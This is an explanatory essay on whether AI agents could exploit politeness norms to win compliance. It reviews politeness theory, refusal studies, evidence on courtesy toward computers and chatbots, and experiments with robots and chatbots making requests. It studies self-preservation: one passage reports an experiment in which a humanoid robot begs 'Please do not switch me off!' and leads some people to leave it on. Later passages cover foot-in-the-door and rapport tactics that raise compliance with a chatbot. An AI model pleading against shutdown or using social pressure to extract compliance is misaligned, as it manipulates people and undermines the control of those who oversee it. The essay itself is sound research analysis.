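# Can AI agents exploit human politeness norms to gain compliance?

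## Why is it hard to refuse a polite request?

Politeness norms are shared expectations about how to treat people considerately, such as answering when someone speaks to you or softening a refusal. They let strangers get along, but they also give a small advantage to anyone making a request, because a flat no breaks them. Fundraisers and salespeople rely on that advantage. AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can contact people or act on their replies) now make requests of people too, and they may be able to exploit the same norms.

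Compliance here means doing what someone asks, whether or not one's beliefs or wishes have changed. A person who lends a phone when asked has complied, whether gladly or reluctantly. Norm exploitation means triggering a politeness norm to get compliance that the person would not give on the merits of the request. Linguists have described in some detail how this mechanism works between people, and psychologists and economists have measured it. Whether a machine can trigger the norm at all is a separate empirical question.

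### Face, and the work of saying no

The central idea is "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the public self-image that a person claims in company. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), he argued that almost any remark can put somebody's face at risk, including the speaker's. People therefore protect each other's face. For example, a guest pretends not to notice that the host has forgotten her name.

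The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on this idea of face, which they split into two wants. Positive face is the want to be liked and approved of, and to have others find one's wishes worth having. Negative face is the want to act freely, without imposition ("negative" here means the absence of interference). A face-threatening act is anything a person says or does that risks damaging the speaker's or the hearer's face. An insult threatens the hearer's positive face, while a request threatens their negative face because it presses them to spend time or money on someone else's purpose.

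Brown and Levinson gave the seriousness of such an act as a sum:

W = D + P + R

W, the weight of the act, is the sum of D, the social distance between speaker and hearer, P, the power the hearer holds over the speaker, and R, the size of the imposition as their culture ranks it. The heavier the act, the more a considerate speaker softens it. Asking a sister for a pen needs almost no softening. Asking a senior colleague one barely knows for a lift to the airport scores high on every term, and most people would apologise profusely, hint at the request, or avoid asking and take a taxi. The terms have no natural unit, so the sum is better for ranking acts than for measuring them.

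The formula describes how speakers choose their words, but it can also be applied to refusals, which are face-threatening acts too. A refusal damages the asker's positive face by treating their wish as not worth the trouble, and it can damage the refuser's by making them look unkind. A polite request probably makes this worse. Someone who has apologised for the bother has shown deference, so a bare "no" looks ruder than it would after a bare demand.

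Refusing a request takes more work than agreeing to it. "Sure" is a complete answer, but a refusal usually needs some hesitation, an apology and a reason, which the refuser has to choose on the spot. "I'm short of cash" is kinder than "I don't want to lend you money", but it has to be true, or at least believable. All this takes time, which the asker can use to press the request. The linguists McCarthy and Carter analysed a scene from the Australian soap opera *Neighbours* in which Clarrie asks Helen whether he can spend an evening at her house. Helen gets as far as "Oh, Clarrie, I" before he assures her that he would be no bother and that it would mean a great deal to the young people having the party. She then agrees.

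Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, tested whether people find it hard to refuse because they don't know what to say. An experimenter asked students arriving at a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over so that the experimenter could briefly take them out of the room. All the students were told they could refuse and still be paid, and half were also given the phrase "I'd rather not" to use. Those given the phrase felt freer to refuse, rating their freedom 4.71 on a seven-point scale against 4.25 for the others. But 70% of them still handed over the phone, compared with 80% of the others, a difference that could be chance with 174 participants. In a second experiment with 323 people, the rates were 78% and 83%, which could also be chance. A pilot with 38 people had shown a much larger drop, from 95% to 58%, but the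 later experiments did not reproduce it. Not having the words is therefore part of the difficulty, but apparently not most of it.

Politeness varies between cultures, and scholars dispute whether Brown and Levinson's theory fits all of them. Critics argue that its stress on personal autonomy reflects Western individualism, and they point to Japanese honorifics, which speakers use even when nothing threatens anyone's face. The idea that everybody has some kind of face to protect has held up better than the theory's specific strategies. The experiments in the rest of this section were done in the United States and Canada, many of them on university campuses, so their percentages may not hold in other cultures.

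### Askers expect too many refusals

People say yes more often than they would if they judged the favour only on its merits, as we would expect if refusing is this uncomfortable. The people who ask are surprised by how often others agree.

In Flynn and Lake (2008), *If you need help, just ask*, participants guessed how many strangers they would have to approach to get a favour, then went out and asked. Stanford GSB's account of the work, *Francis Flynn* (2008), lists the favours as lending a mobile phone, filling in a questionnaire, and walking with the participant for at least two blocks towards the campus gym. Participants overestimated the number of people they would need to ask by about 50%. Volunteers raising money for a leukaemia charity, who had more at stake, also overestimated this number, and they underestimated the average donation by $17. Vanessa Bohns, who published the 2008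 paper as Lake, later reviewed the research that followed. By then participants had approached more than 14,000 strangers, and Bohns (2016), *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, reports that they underestimated compliance by an average of 48%.

Flynn and Lake's explanation is that askers think about how much a yes would burden the other person, while the person being asked thinks about the downsides of saying no. Askers also misjudge which requests are hardest to refuse. They thought a meaningful look would get them more help than a direct question, whereas people imagining themselves as the helper said they would be more swayed by a direct question. With a hint, the helper can pretend not to have understood.

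People also underestimate how often others will agree to do something wrong. In *Underestimating Our Influence over Others' Unethical Behavior and Decisions* (Bohns, Roghanizad and Xu, 2013), students asked other students for mildly unethical favours. In one experiment, they asked strangers to sign a form falsely stating that they had heard about a new course. Askers expected to approach 8.5 people to get three signatures and needed 4.4. In another, they asked strangers to write the word "pickle" in pen in what looked like a library book, supposedly as a prank. They expected to need 10.7 people and needed 4.7. Roughly two in three strangers agreed in each case, and some of their remarks show that they knew writing in the book was vandalism. In the form-signing experiment, askers who expected others to feel more comfortable saying no also expected to need more attempts (a correlation of 0.48).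 This fits the idea that askers underestimate their influence because they overlook how uncomfortable it is to refuse.

People also misjudge their own compliance. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked one group whether they would permit an intrusive search and asked another group to submit to one. Only 27% of the first group said they would allow it, but 92% of the second group did. The gap appeared again with searches of bags and purses, and it persisted when people were offered money for accurate predictions. When people say in a survey that they would refuse a request, that is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if asked in person.

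People agree to requests more often in person than by email. In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), students each asked ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either face to face or by email. In person, the askers predicted that 5.08 out of ten would agree, and 7.15 did. By email, they predicted 5.53, and 0.21 did. Many of those emails may have gone unread, and ignoring a message is different from refusing a person. But the gap was still large in a second experiment, which counted only people who had agreed to a small paid task before being asked to do some unpaid proofreading. Of every seven, 5.43 agreed in person and 2.43 by email. (Only 44 of the 210 people emailed had responded at all, so the email figure rests on resampling a small group.) People asked by email reported slightly less discomfort about refusing than those asked in person, and much less trust in the asker.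 The askers' misjudgments of trust and empathy explained their wrong predictions better than their misjudgments of discomfort did.

### A model with three quantities

It helps to write the decision down. Let v be what doing the favour is worth to the person, in dollars: sympathy for the asker, pleasure in helping, interest in the cause. Let c be what the favour costs them in time, money or risk. And let s be the social cost of refusing, meaning the discomfort, guilt or embarrassment they expect from saying no. Complying leaves the person with v − c. Refusing leaves them with −s. They comply when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to

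v + s > c

In an invented example, 100 people have values of v spread evenly from 0 to 10 dollars, and a favour costs each of them 5 dollars. If refusing causes no discomfort (s = 0), the 50 people with v above 5 comply. If refusing is as unpleasant as losing 3 dollars, the 80 people with v above 2 comply. If it is as unpleasant as losing 1 dollar, the 60 people with v above 4 comply. The extra 30 or 10 people value the favour at less than it costs them and comply only because of the pressure.

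The pressure also hurts people who refuse. With s at 3, the 80 people who comply gain an average of 1 dollar each and the 20 who refuse lose 3 dollars each, for a total gain of 20 dollars. With s at 0, the total gain would have been 125 dollars. A high compliance rate therefore doesn't rule out that most people would rather not have received the request.

The rate also doesn't show whether v or s produced it. Eighty people would still comply if s were zero and v ranged from 3 to 13. Zhao and Epley raise this objection to the usual reading of the Flynn and Lake results in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*. People tend to assume that others act out of self-interest, so askers may underestimate goodwill as well as how awkward it is to refuse. I see no way to tell from the number of yeses which mistake askers are making, and they are probably making both.

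The sum is also too simple. *Why “Yes” Is More Powerful Than “No”*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a follow-up in which strangers were just as likely to deface a library book for free as for a dollar. If the dollar only added to v, a few more people should have agreed. Perhaps payment turns a favour into a transaction, which is easier to decline, so v rises while s falls. This is a guess, but it is a reason to use the model to keep the quantities separate rather than to make forecasts.

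### Letting people avoid the question

To measure s separately, an experimenter has to remove it without changing goodwill. One way is to let people avoid the asker. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, did this with a door-to-door fundraising drive that reached 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Some households got no warning, and others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got the flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. People who enjoy giving should make a point of being home, while those who give only because refusing is awkward should be out or tick the box.

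Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut that by about 9% and the flyer with the box by about 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, and the economists think this is because willing donors stayed in and roughly offset the reluctant ones who stayed out. The flyer with the box reduced giving by 28% for a well-liked local children's hospital and 40% for an unfamiliar out-of-state charity. The drop is statistically significant for the two charities pooled but not for the hospital alone. Almost all of it came from gifts of $10 or less, an amount people often give just to end a conversation.

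Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. If the flyer had made the charity look second-rate, large gifts should have fallen too, and they did not. If people wanted to give but disliked spending time on the doorstep, they could have posted a cheque or given online, but only one household out of 7,668 did.

DellaVigna and colleagues then estimated the size of the pressure, using a similar but more elaborate model than the one above. In their model, the social cost is highest for giving nothing, shrinks steadily with each dollar given, and disappears at $10. They estimated the social cost of giving nothing at about $3.80 for the hospital and $1.40 for the other charity. Pressure of this size would not make people donate if they cared nothing for the cause, since they would be giving $10 to avoid $3.80 of awkwardness. It can, however, lead people with some sympathy for the cause to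 give when they otherwise would not, or to give more than they wanted. The same model estimates that about half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter.

On average, each visit left the household worse off, by $1.10 when the visitor was collecting for the hospital and $0.44 for the other charity. The better-liked cause did more harm per visit because refusing it felt worse. Unlike the door-opening rates, these figures depend on the structure of the economists' model, so I would give them less weight. In a summary published by Oxford University Press (2012), the three economists say they expect similar results from other high-pressure methods, such as phone drives and charity auctions, and weaker ones from letters. This agrees with the email experiment, since the pressure depends on having someone to disappoint.

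### Pressure is not persuasion, obedience, trust or deceit

Argument and deception also get people to say yes, and their effects are easy to mistake for those of politeness. Argument changes how worthwhile or burdensome a person thinks the favour is. If it succeeds, the person would still comply after the asker had left the room. Deception changes the same beliefs with false information. Politeness pressure can leave those beliefs unchanged and still produce a yes, because it makes refusing more uncomfortable. The tick-box is a decent practical test, because compliance that disappears when people can decline quietly and without discomfort was probably not the result of persuasion. Real requests often mix these kinds of influence. The library-book script included an invented story about a prank, so it combined a little deceit with the awkwardness of refusing, although the story gave strangers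 hardly any reason to want the word "pickle" in a book.

Obedience to authority is harder to separate from politeness. People obey because they fear a penalty or because they think the other person has the right to give orders. An experimenter asking for a student's phone has some of that authority, and a police officer has much more. Sommers and Bohns argue in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* that even with the police, much of the pressure to comply is social. People who know they may refuse a search still find it hard to do so, which, on this account, is why reading them their rights helps so little. The phone experiments support this, since most participants complied even after being told that refusing carried no penalty. But the 92% compliance rate doesn't measure courtesy alone, because a stranger on the street asking to search people's phones would presumably get fewer of them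 to agree.

People can feel more pressure to follow advice even when they trust it less. The best evidence for this comes from research on conflicts of interest. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that this can happen when an adviser admits to having a personal stake. This is partly because people feel they should help the adviser get the bonus. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2019), by the same three researchers, describes another motive, the fear that turning down the advice will look like an accusation. A patient who declines a drug trial might just dislike risk, but once the doctor has mentioned a referral fee, declining looks like accusing the doctor of recommending the trial for the money.

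In an experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a man offered 253 passengers $5 each for a short survey, then let them swap the cash for a lottery paying between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72. With no advice, 8% took the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he recommended it and disclosed that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% did, even though those passengers rated him as less trustworthy.

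The result is striking but narrow. The rise came from the women, who went from 15% to 47%, while the men went from 32% to 29%. The only adviser was a middle-aged man, and the measured increase in insinuation anxiety across all passengers fell just short of significance. In three other experiments, people only imagined a doctor's advice. Disclosure made them more anxious about giving offence but did not raise their stated willingness to comply, and in two of the experiments it lowered that willingness. The researchers suspect that people underrate the discomfort when they only imagine it, which the gap between 27% and 92% in the search experiments makes plausible. Still, the paper's only evidence that disclosure raises actual compliance through this fear comes from the experiment on one boat.

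One of the imagined-doctor experiments, with 785 participants, varied who revealed the doctor's conflict of interest. Participants who learned of it from a sheet handed over by a receptionist distrusted the advice about as much as those told by the doctor. But they were somewhat less worried about giving offence and less inclined to follow the recommendation. The doctor might not know what they had read, so they could say no without seeming to accuse anyone.

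## Do people treat machines with courtesy?

In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford University reported that people were polite to computers, even though computers cannot take offence. Much of the later work on chatbots and robots relies on that finding, but it has held up poorly in repeat experiments. Many people do, however, say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots.

### A computer that asked about itself

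The Stanford experiment builds on people's habit of softening a judgment when they give it to the person it concerns. Reeves and Nass (1996) point out in *The Media Equation* that if a writer phoned to ask whether you liked their book, you would probably say it was fine, even if you didn't like it. You might answer someone else more frankly. If people also soften their judgment of a computer when that computer asks for it, they are extending to it a courtesy meant for people.

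Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested this with 30 people using a text-based computer and then with 30 using one that spoke. In the text version, each student read 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and rated how much they already knew about each. To make the session feel like an interaction, the experimenters said that the computer would choose facts to suit the student's knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20. Students then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. The computer marked the same eight answers correct for every student and, as it did so, displayed praise for its own teaching, which made clear what a polite opinion of the computer would be.

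Finally, the students judged the tutoring and the marking against a list of adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". One group answered on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical machine elsewhere, and a third on paper. The first group gave the kindest ratings. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, gives the original averages as 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. Answers on the same computer also varied less from student to student. The Stanford group took this as another sign of white lies, since honest opinions differ more than polite ones. The version with a voice produced the same pattern.

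The experimenters tried to make the computer impersonal. It was text-based, with no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer", never "I". The students used computers every day and knew they were dealing with a machine.

### The theory built on the result

The experiment became the standard example for the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which holds that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know these are machines. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, describe politeness as an overlearned behaviour, meaning one practised so often that it no longer needs thought. "Mindless" means that a person responds to the features that fit a familiar social situation, such as a question, and overlooks those that don't. So people need not believe that the computer has feelings, and they are not deliberately playing along.

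Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary reason for this. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain never developed an automatic way of treating machines differently. They concluded that everybody responds like this, whatever their age or experience. If they are right, thirty years of living with computers should not have changed how people respond, which makes the theory easier to test.

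*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) sets out two limits on the theory. The machine must show enough social cues (features that make it seem like a person), and people must see it as the source of the message, not just a channel for someone else's. Nobody has defined how many cues are enough, so a defender of CASA can always blame a failed experiment on too few. But the original experiment found the effect with a text-based computer that had hardly any, so that defence is harder to sustain when the failed experiment used a talking robot with arms.

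### Later experiments mostly find no effect

Gambino and colleagues count two variants of the experiment as support, but both gave much weaker results than the original. Hoffmann and colleagues (2009) had 63 people rate a life-sized virtual character. The participants rated it as more competent when the character itself asked for the ratings, but no friendlier or more natural. Carolus and colleagues (2018) had 108 people rate a smartphone. Their ratings were no different whether they answered on that phone or on another one that the experimenters supplied, and were harsher only when they answered on their own phone.

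FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1999 paper and marks it as failed. In that attempt, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had 107 students at the German armed forces' university in Munich chat for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper made small talk on topics such as favourite colours and pets. Either Pepper, another robot called NAO or a tablet computer then read out questions about how likeable Pepper was and how well the conversation had gone.

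Ratings did not differ significantly whether Pepper asked for itself, NAO asked or a tablet was used. On a five-point scale, likeability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when NAO asked and 3.09 on the tablet. Ratings of the conversation averaged 4.16, 4.13 and 4.36, in the same order. The tablet's averages were the highest on both measures, but if courtesy had raised the ratings, they should have been the lowest and Pepper's the highest.

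In the comparison closest to the original, between Pepper and NAO, likeability ratings did differ in the predicted direction, but the experiment was too small to show whether that was chance. Leichtmann and Nitsch calculated that they would have needed 222 people to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. People also have little to be tactful about after a short, pleasant chat. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect, like the one Nass reported, than against any effect at all.

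Heyselaar repeated the original desktop computer experiment with the same scripts, leaving out only the group that answered on paper. The study had 132 participants, most of them Dutch students, compared with ten per group at Stanford. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or a different one. The answers also did not vary less on the same computer. An effect as large as the original would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of this size.

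Heyselaar's explanation is that CASA holds only for "emergent" technology. A computer that taught, marked and commented on its own performance was a novelty in the early 1990s but ordinary by 2022. Some indirect evidence fits this explanation, since several positive results came from devices that were new at the time, such as talking navigation systems in 2005. If the explanation is right, people's courtesy towards today's chatbots and robots will also wear off.

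A simpler possibility is that the original effect was never there, or was much smaller than it looked, because groups of ten can produce large differences by chance. The Munich experiment is also evidence against the novelty explanation. Only five of those 107 students had ever taken part in a robot study, so Pepper was probably about as new to them as a tutoring computer was to a student in 1994, yet they showed no clear sign of courtesy.

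Heyselaar also worries that people today assume all computers share data through the internet. They might be equally polite on both machines because they expect the tutor to receive their ratings either way. The results don't rule this out. Both averages in 2022 were close to the "polite" average from Stanford, though ratings from different countries three decades apart are hardly comparable.

### Leaving a choice for a robot

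Courtesy can also include small acts of consideration, such as not taking the last of something. Psychologists measure this with a "social mindfulness" task. A person picks one of three items, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing that somebody else will choose next. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the next person a choice of colour.

Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, including Heyselaar, tried the task with robots in *One size fits all?* (2026). First, 32 people took home Cozmo, a small robot that displays emotions and plays games, and spent at least 20 minutes a day with it for three days. By the end they rated it as more humanlike, but their choices were no more considerate when Cozmo would pick next than when nobody would.

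The researchers suspected that the items were at fault, because robots have little use for things like pens. They asked 180 people to rate how useful various objects were to humans and to robots, and the items from the standard task scored 5.76 out of 10 for humans and 1.30 for robots. For a second experiment, they chose items of similar use to both, such as USB keys and HDMI cables. This time the 200 participants, who worked online with pictures and descriptions, did make considerate choices, and the researchers detected no difference between human and robot partners. Describing the robot as having emotions and intentions barely changed the shift towards considerate choices, which was 7% with that description and 6.8% without it.

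This is better evidence of courtesy to machines than anything from the rating experiments, but the courtesy doesn't look mindless. People left the robot a choice when it could plausibly use one, which suggests that they had thought about what a robot needs. They also gave up very little, because the USB keys were imaginary and few people care which colour they get.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Stanford design with a language-model chatbot or a voice assistant. It would be easy to have a chatbot ask half its users to rate its help while the other half answer the same questions on a plain web form. A modern chatbot offers far more social cues than a 1990s tutoring program did, so the failures with desktop computers don't settle how people would respond to one.

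Other experiments do show that it matters what people think they are talking to. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 492 people, in which an AI could create more closeness than a human partner in text conversations, but only if the researchers labelled it as human. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people worked harder to make a good impression on an interviewer presented as human than on one presented as a computer. Closeness and impression management are not quite courtesy, but both results count against the strong reading of CASA, in which knowing that one is dealing with a machine makes no difference.

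### Saying please to a chatbot

Surveys suggest that courtesy to chatbots is common. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that 67% of American and 71% of British AI users say they are polite to it. Novyny.LIVE's *Afraid of a machine uprising*, which covers the same survey of just over 1,000 people, reports that most of the polite users gave common courtesy as their reason. In 2026, Talker Research polled 2,000 American office workers who use AI for the training company TripleTen, and 86% said they use "please" and "thank you" with it, though only 27% said they do so every time.

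The figures depend heavily on the question. In a 17-country YouGov survey republished by the American television station KTVZ, 21% of women and 17% of men who use AI said they were always polite to it, while 29% of women and 33% of men said they rarely or never were.

Records of what people type show much less courtesy than the surveys do. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to label 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. The tool classed 81.5% as blunt, 11.6% as neutral, 5.6% as polite, 0.9% as rude and 0.4% as deferential. It gave each conversation a single label, so a long exchange with one "please" may not have counted as polite. The surveys also covered different people. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people overstate their manners.

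Courtesy also seems to be declining. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, taken from conversations that users had made public. The share of requests with a politeness marker fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. The comparison can't show that individual users became less polite, because far more people used ChatGPT in 2025 and the newcomers may have been blunter than the early users.

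*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) summarises an experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, with 1,684 participants, in which politeness towards an AI also declined within a single session. It declined faster than politeness between humans, but giving the AI a humanlike face slowed the decline.

### Why a "thank you" is weak evidence of pressure

A person can say "please" to a chatbot without feeling that they owe it anything. Typing the word takes a second, so the cost c in the condition v + s > c is close to zero, and even a weak habit is enough to make someone do it. Giving a computer a slightly kinder rating takes just as little effort. Neither behaviour shows that s, the social cost of refusing, is large enough to make someone hand over money, time or personal data. Showing that would take an experiment in which a machine asks the person to give up more.

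The reasons that people give for being polite to chatbots concern their own results, character or future safety, and don't require them to think that the chatbot would be hurt. Some of the office workers thought that polite requests get better answers. Others worried that rudeness to a machine might become a habit and carry over to people. In another, undated poll by Talker Research, 39% of 2,000 Americans thought that past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account.

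The best evidence that people feel a duty to be polite to AI is that 64% of the office workers called it important to show AI common courtesy. But people who felt this strongly would presumably be uncomfortable being curt, and most of the Claude conversations were curt. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by the chatbot vendor Tidio, which found that users both swear at chatbots and thank them, often in the same conversation, and this fits habit better than duty.

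### Rival explanations and their predictions

If politeness to machines is mindless in the way CASA describes, people should stay polite even after decades of use, and they should be more polite to machines that more closely resemble people. The effect of the humanlike face fits this account, but the fading within a session and Heyselaar's result do not. Gambino and colleagues point out that the experiments that contradict CASA did not check whether participants were acting mindlessly. Some may have noticed they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it like one.

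People who are polite to a computer don't seem to be thinking of its programmer. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the people who wrote the software. The two groups responded differently, which would not be expected if people already had the programmer in mind. A second study, which replaced the programmer with an imagined person in another room, had a similar result.

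Some evidence still supports the idea that courtesy toward machines is meant for an unseen human. The students in Munich said they had thought little about Pepper's programmer, averaging 2.54 on a five-point scale, but they averaged 3.30 for thoughts of "the human behind the machine". Chatbot users also know that a company may keep their conversations. If the idea is right, people should be more courteous the more they suspect that somebody is reading, and growing used to AI shouldn't by itself make them less courteous.

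A third explanation is that people are polite to machines to protect their own self-image. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle treats politeness to AI as a form of respect for oneself. In the language of face, the user's own face is at risk, because they don't want to be someone who barks orders. This kind of courtesy should survive familiarity, because it depends on the user's standards rather than on the machine. The overall share of polite users would then fall only as blunter people took up chatbots, which is one possible reading of the decline that Šekrst and Karlić measured. But self-respect alone doesn't easily explain why courtesy would fade more slowly when the machine has a humanlike face.

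Under CASA, people apply scripts from human conversation to machines. A script is a remembered routine for a type of situation, like ordering a drink at a bar. Gambino and colleagues propose that people with years of practice have learned separate scripts for machines, which they follow just as mindlessly. If so, the form of courtesy would change with experience as people learned the routine that suits each kind of device.

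Some conversation records fit the idea that people follow a separate script when talking to machines. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that "please" was relatively rare in a user's first message, became more common in the next and then dropped off, while thanks came mostly in the last message. Between people, the first request is usually the one with a "please". Šekrst and Karlić also found that requests shrank to fragments, so that a user who might once have typed "translate this to English" now types "to English". The idea is weak because almost any pattern can be called a script once someone has observed it. A fairer test would follow the same users for months from their first use of a chatbot and vary how humanlike it seemed.

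Of the four, learned scripts seem to fit the records best, though not by much. If that is right, the bluntness people now show chatbots may not protect them from AI agents. They learned it by giving orders to machines, so they have little practice responding when a machine makes the request. They might then fall back on the manners they use with each other.

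## Do people give in when a robot or chatbot asks for something?

People can usually be polite to a machine without giving anything up, but doing what it asks can take time, effort or money. Researchers have had robots and chatbots plead, apologise, do favours and ask strangers for directions, and have counted how many people complied. Some of these appeals worked. In many of the experiments, though, people gave up very little by saying yes, and they may have been trying to please the human experimenter behind the machine.

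### A robot that begged to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested whether people would switch off a robot that begged them not to. The 85 participants, almost all students, each spent about ten minutes alone with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter told them they were testing a new algorithm, but secretly controlled the robot from another room. For about half of them, the robot was sociable: it joked, gave its own opinions and mentioned that its birthday was on Saturday. For the others, it kept to the task, confirming each answer and moving on.

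The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The robot stayed silent for about half of each group, but for the rest it cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that the light would not come back.

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the robot had been sociable made no detectable difference to the decision. People liked the sociable version better, though, and those who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards.

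Among the people who tried to switch it off, average hesitation was 4.7 seconds when the robot was silent and 10 seconds when it objected. Almost all of the increase came from the people whose robot had kept to the task:

| Earlier conversation | Robot silent | Robot objected |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 5.05 seconds | 6.19 seconds |
| Task only | 4.28 seconds | 14.36 seconds |

The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would hesitate longest over a robot that had chatted with them. They suggest that a businesslike machine's sudden show of fear clashed with people's impression of it, and that people needed time to make sense of this. If so, the long pause reflects confusion more than sympathy. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from only about 14 people, whose times varied so much that a few very long pauses could have produced most of the difference.

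The reasons people gave for leaving the robot on are better evidence that refusing is socially uncomfortable. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. One wrote that he would have felt guilty. Some of the other reasons had little to do with the plea. Three people said they were free to choose, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

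Still, 30% is a modest success rate for a request that was so easy to grant. With c close to zero in the condition v + s > c, even slight discomfort about refusing (s) should have been enough to make people comply, but the experimenter's remark probably pushed them the other way. On average, participants placed the remark about midway between a request and a free choice, so many of them had heard two requests, one from a robot and one from a person. Most people did what the person had suggested.

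Earlier experiments that Horstmann and colleagues review suggest that a robot's distress does little to stop people from following a firm instruction. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot victim, every participant went up to the maximum voltage when the experimenter urged them on, despite feeling uncomfortable and showing compassion for the robot. In another experiment, every participant followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. Companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends or partners, make emotional appeals with no experimenter there to counter them, and their users may be much more attached to them than a student is to a robot after ten minutes.

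### Asking passers-by for help

Robots that work in public sometimes need a stranger to open a door, show them the way or free them from snow. Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *I Can’t Help Myself! "Asking for Help" through an Elicitation Study*, drove a wheeled robot with a screen around two university buildings and had it ask people for directions to nearby lifts, water fountains and lecture halls. In some sessions, the robot had a synthetic voice and its screen showed only a sound wave, so that it seemed to be acting alone. People gave it directions in 34 of 151 attempts (23%). In other sessions, the screen showed the operator's face, and people gave directions in 34 of 51 attempts (67%).

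Giving directions takes a few seconds, so 23% is a low rate. Most of the people who answered the robot but turned it down did so politely, as they might with a person, saying "no", "I'm sorry" or "I don't know". Others ignored the robot, and one person hid from it. The harshest response was to the version with a human face on its screen. Somebody looked at the operator, swore at the "evil robot" and told it to die.

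The two versions ran on different days, and the seemingly autonomous robot's screen went black whenever it was not speaking, which may have put people off. By contrast, an earlier experiment by Srinivasan and Takayama found that people helped a robot more quickly when they thought it was autonomous than when they thought a person was operating it. That experiment used a different task and robot, though, and faster help does not necessarily mean that more people help.

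Srinivasan and Takayama also tested polite wording. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) reports that people were more likely to help the robot when it asked politely than when it asked directly. Brown and Levinson's theory would predict this, but the result doesn't show why people helped. They may have felt respected, or felt awkward about saying no.

Later research has mostly measured what people think of polite robots rather than what they will do for them. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies in which a robotic arm or a wheeled robot laid a table. The studies used three politeness rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff: don't impose, give options and be friendly. At the lowest level of politeness, the arm simply started work. At the highest, it introduced itself, said it would be happy to help and let people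 choose when it should begin. People enjoyed and trusted the politest version most. But the robot was helping people, not asking them for help, so these ratings can't show whether politeness would have made people more likely to comply with a request.

The earlier studies that Kumar and colleagues review had mixed results. Making a robot receptionist more polite improved people's opinion of it but not their performance in a direction-giving task. In another experiment, polite gestures were associated with more compliance, but too much politeness had a negative effect. People who trained with a rude robot disliked it but exercised harder.

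Politeness may be more useful to a machine that bargains. Cox and colleagues summarise an experiment by Terada and colleagues in which an animated character negotiated with people. The character won larger concessions when it hinted at what it wanted, while a friendlier kind of politeness led to fairer deals. Hints are usually easier to ignore than direct questions, but they may work better in a negotiation because both sides already expect to give something up.

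### Small requests, large requests and favours

Salespeople often start with a request that is easy to grant, a technique called "foot-in-the-door". The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated it in 1966. They phoned housewives with a few questions about household products, and three days later asked to send a team to go through their cupboards for two hours. The women who had answered the questions were about twice as likely to agree as women who received only the large request. The usual explanation is that people who have helped once see themselves as someone who helps, and they like to be consistent.

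An online experiment with 153 German participants tested whether people would agree to a bank chatbot's request more often after a smaller one. Participants asked the chatbot whether they could use their debit card in the United States. After answering, it asked them to fill in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes. The odds of agreeing were 2.5 times as high among participants who had first given the chatbot a star rating. The odds were also almost four times as high when the chatbot called itself Alex, made small talk and reacted to how people said they were feeling.

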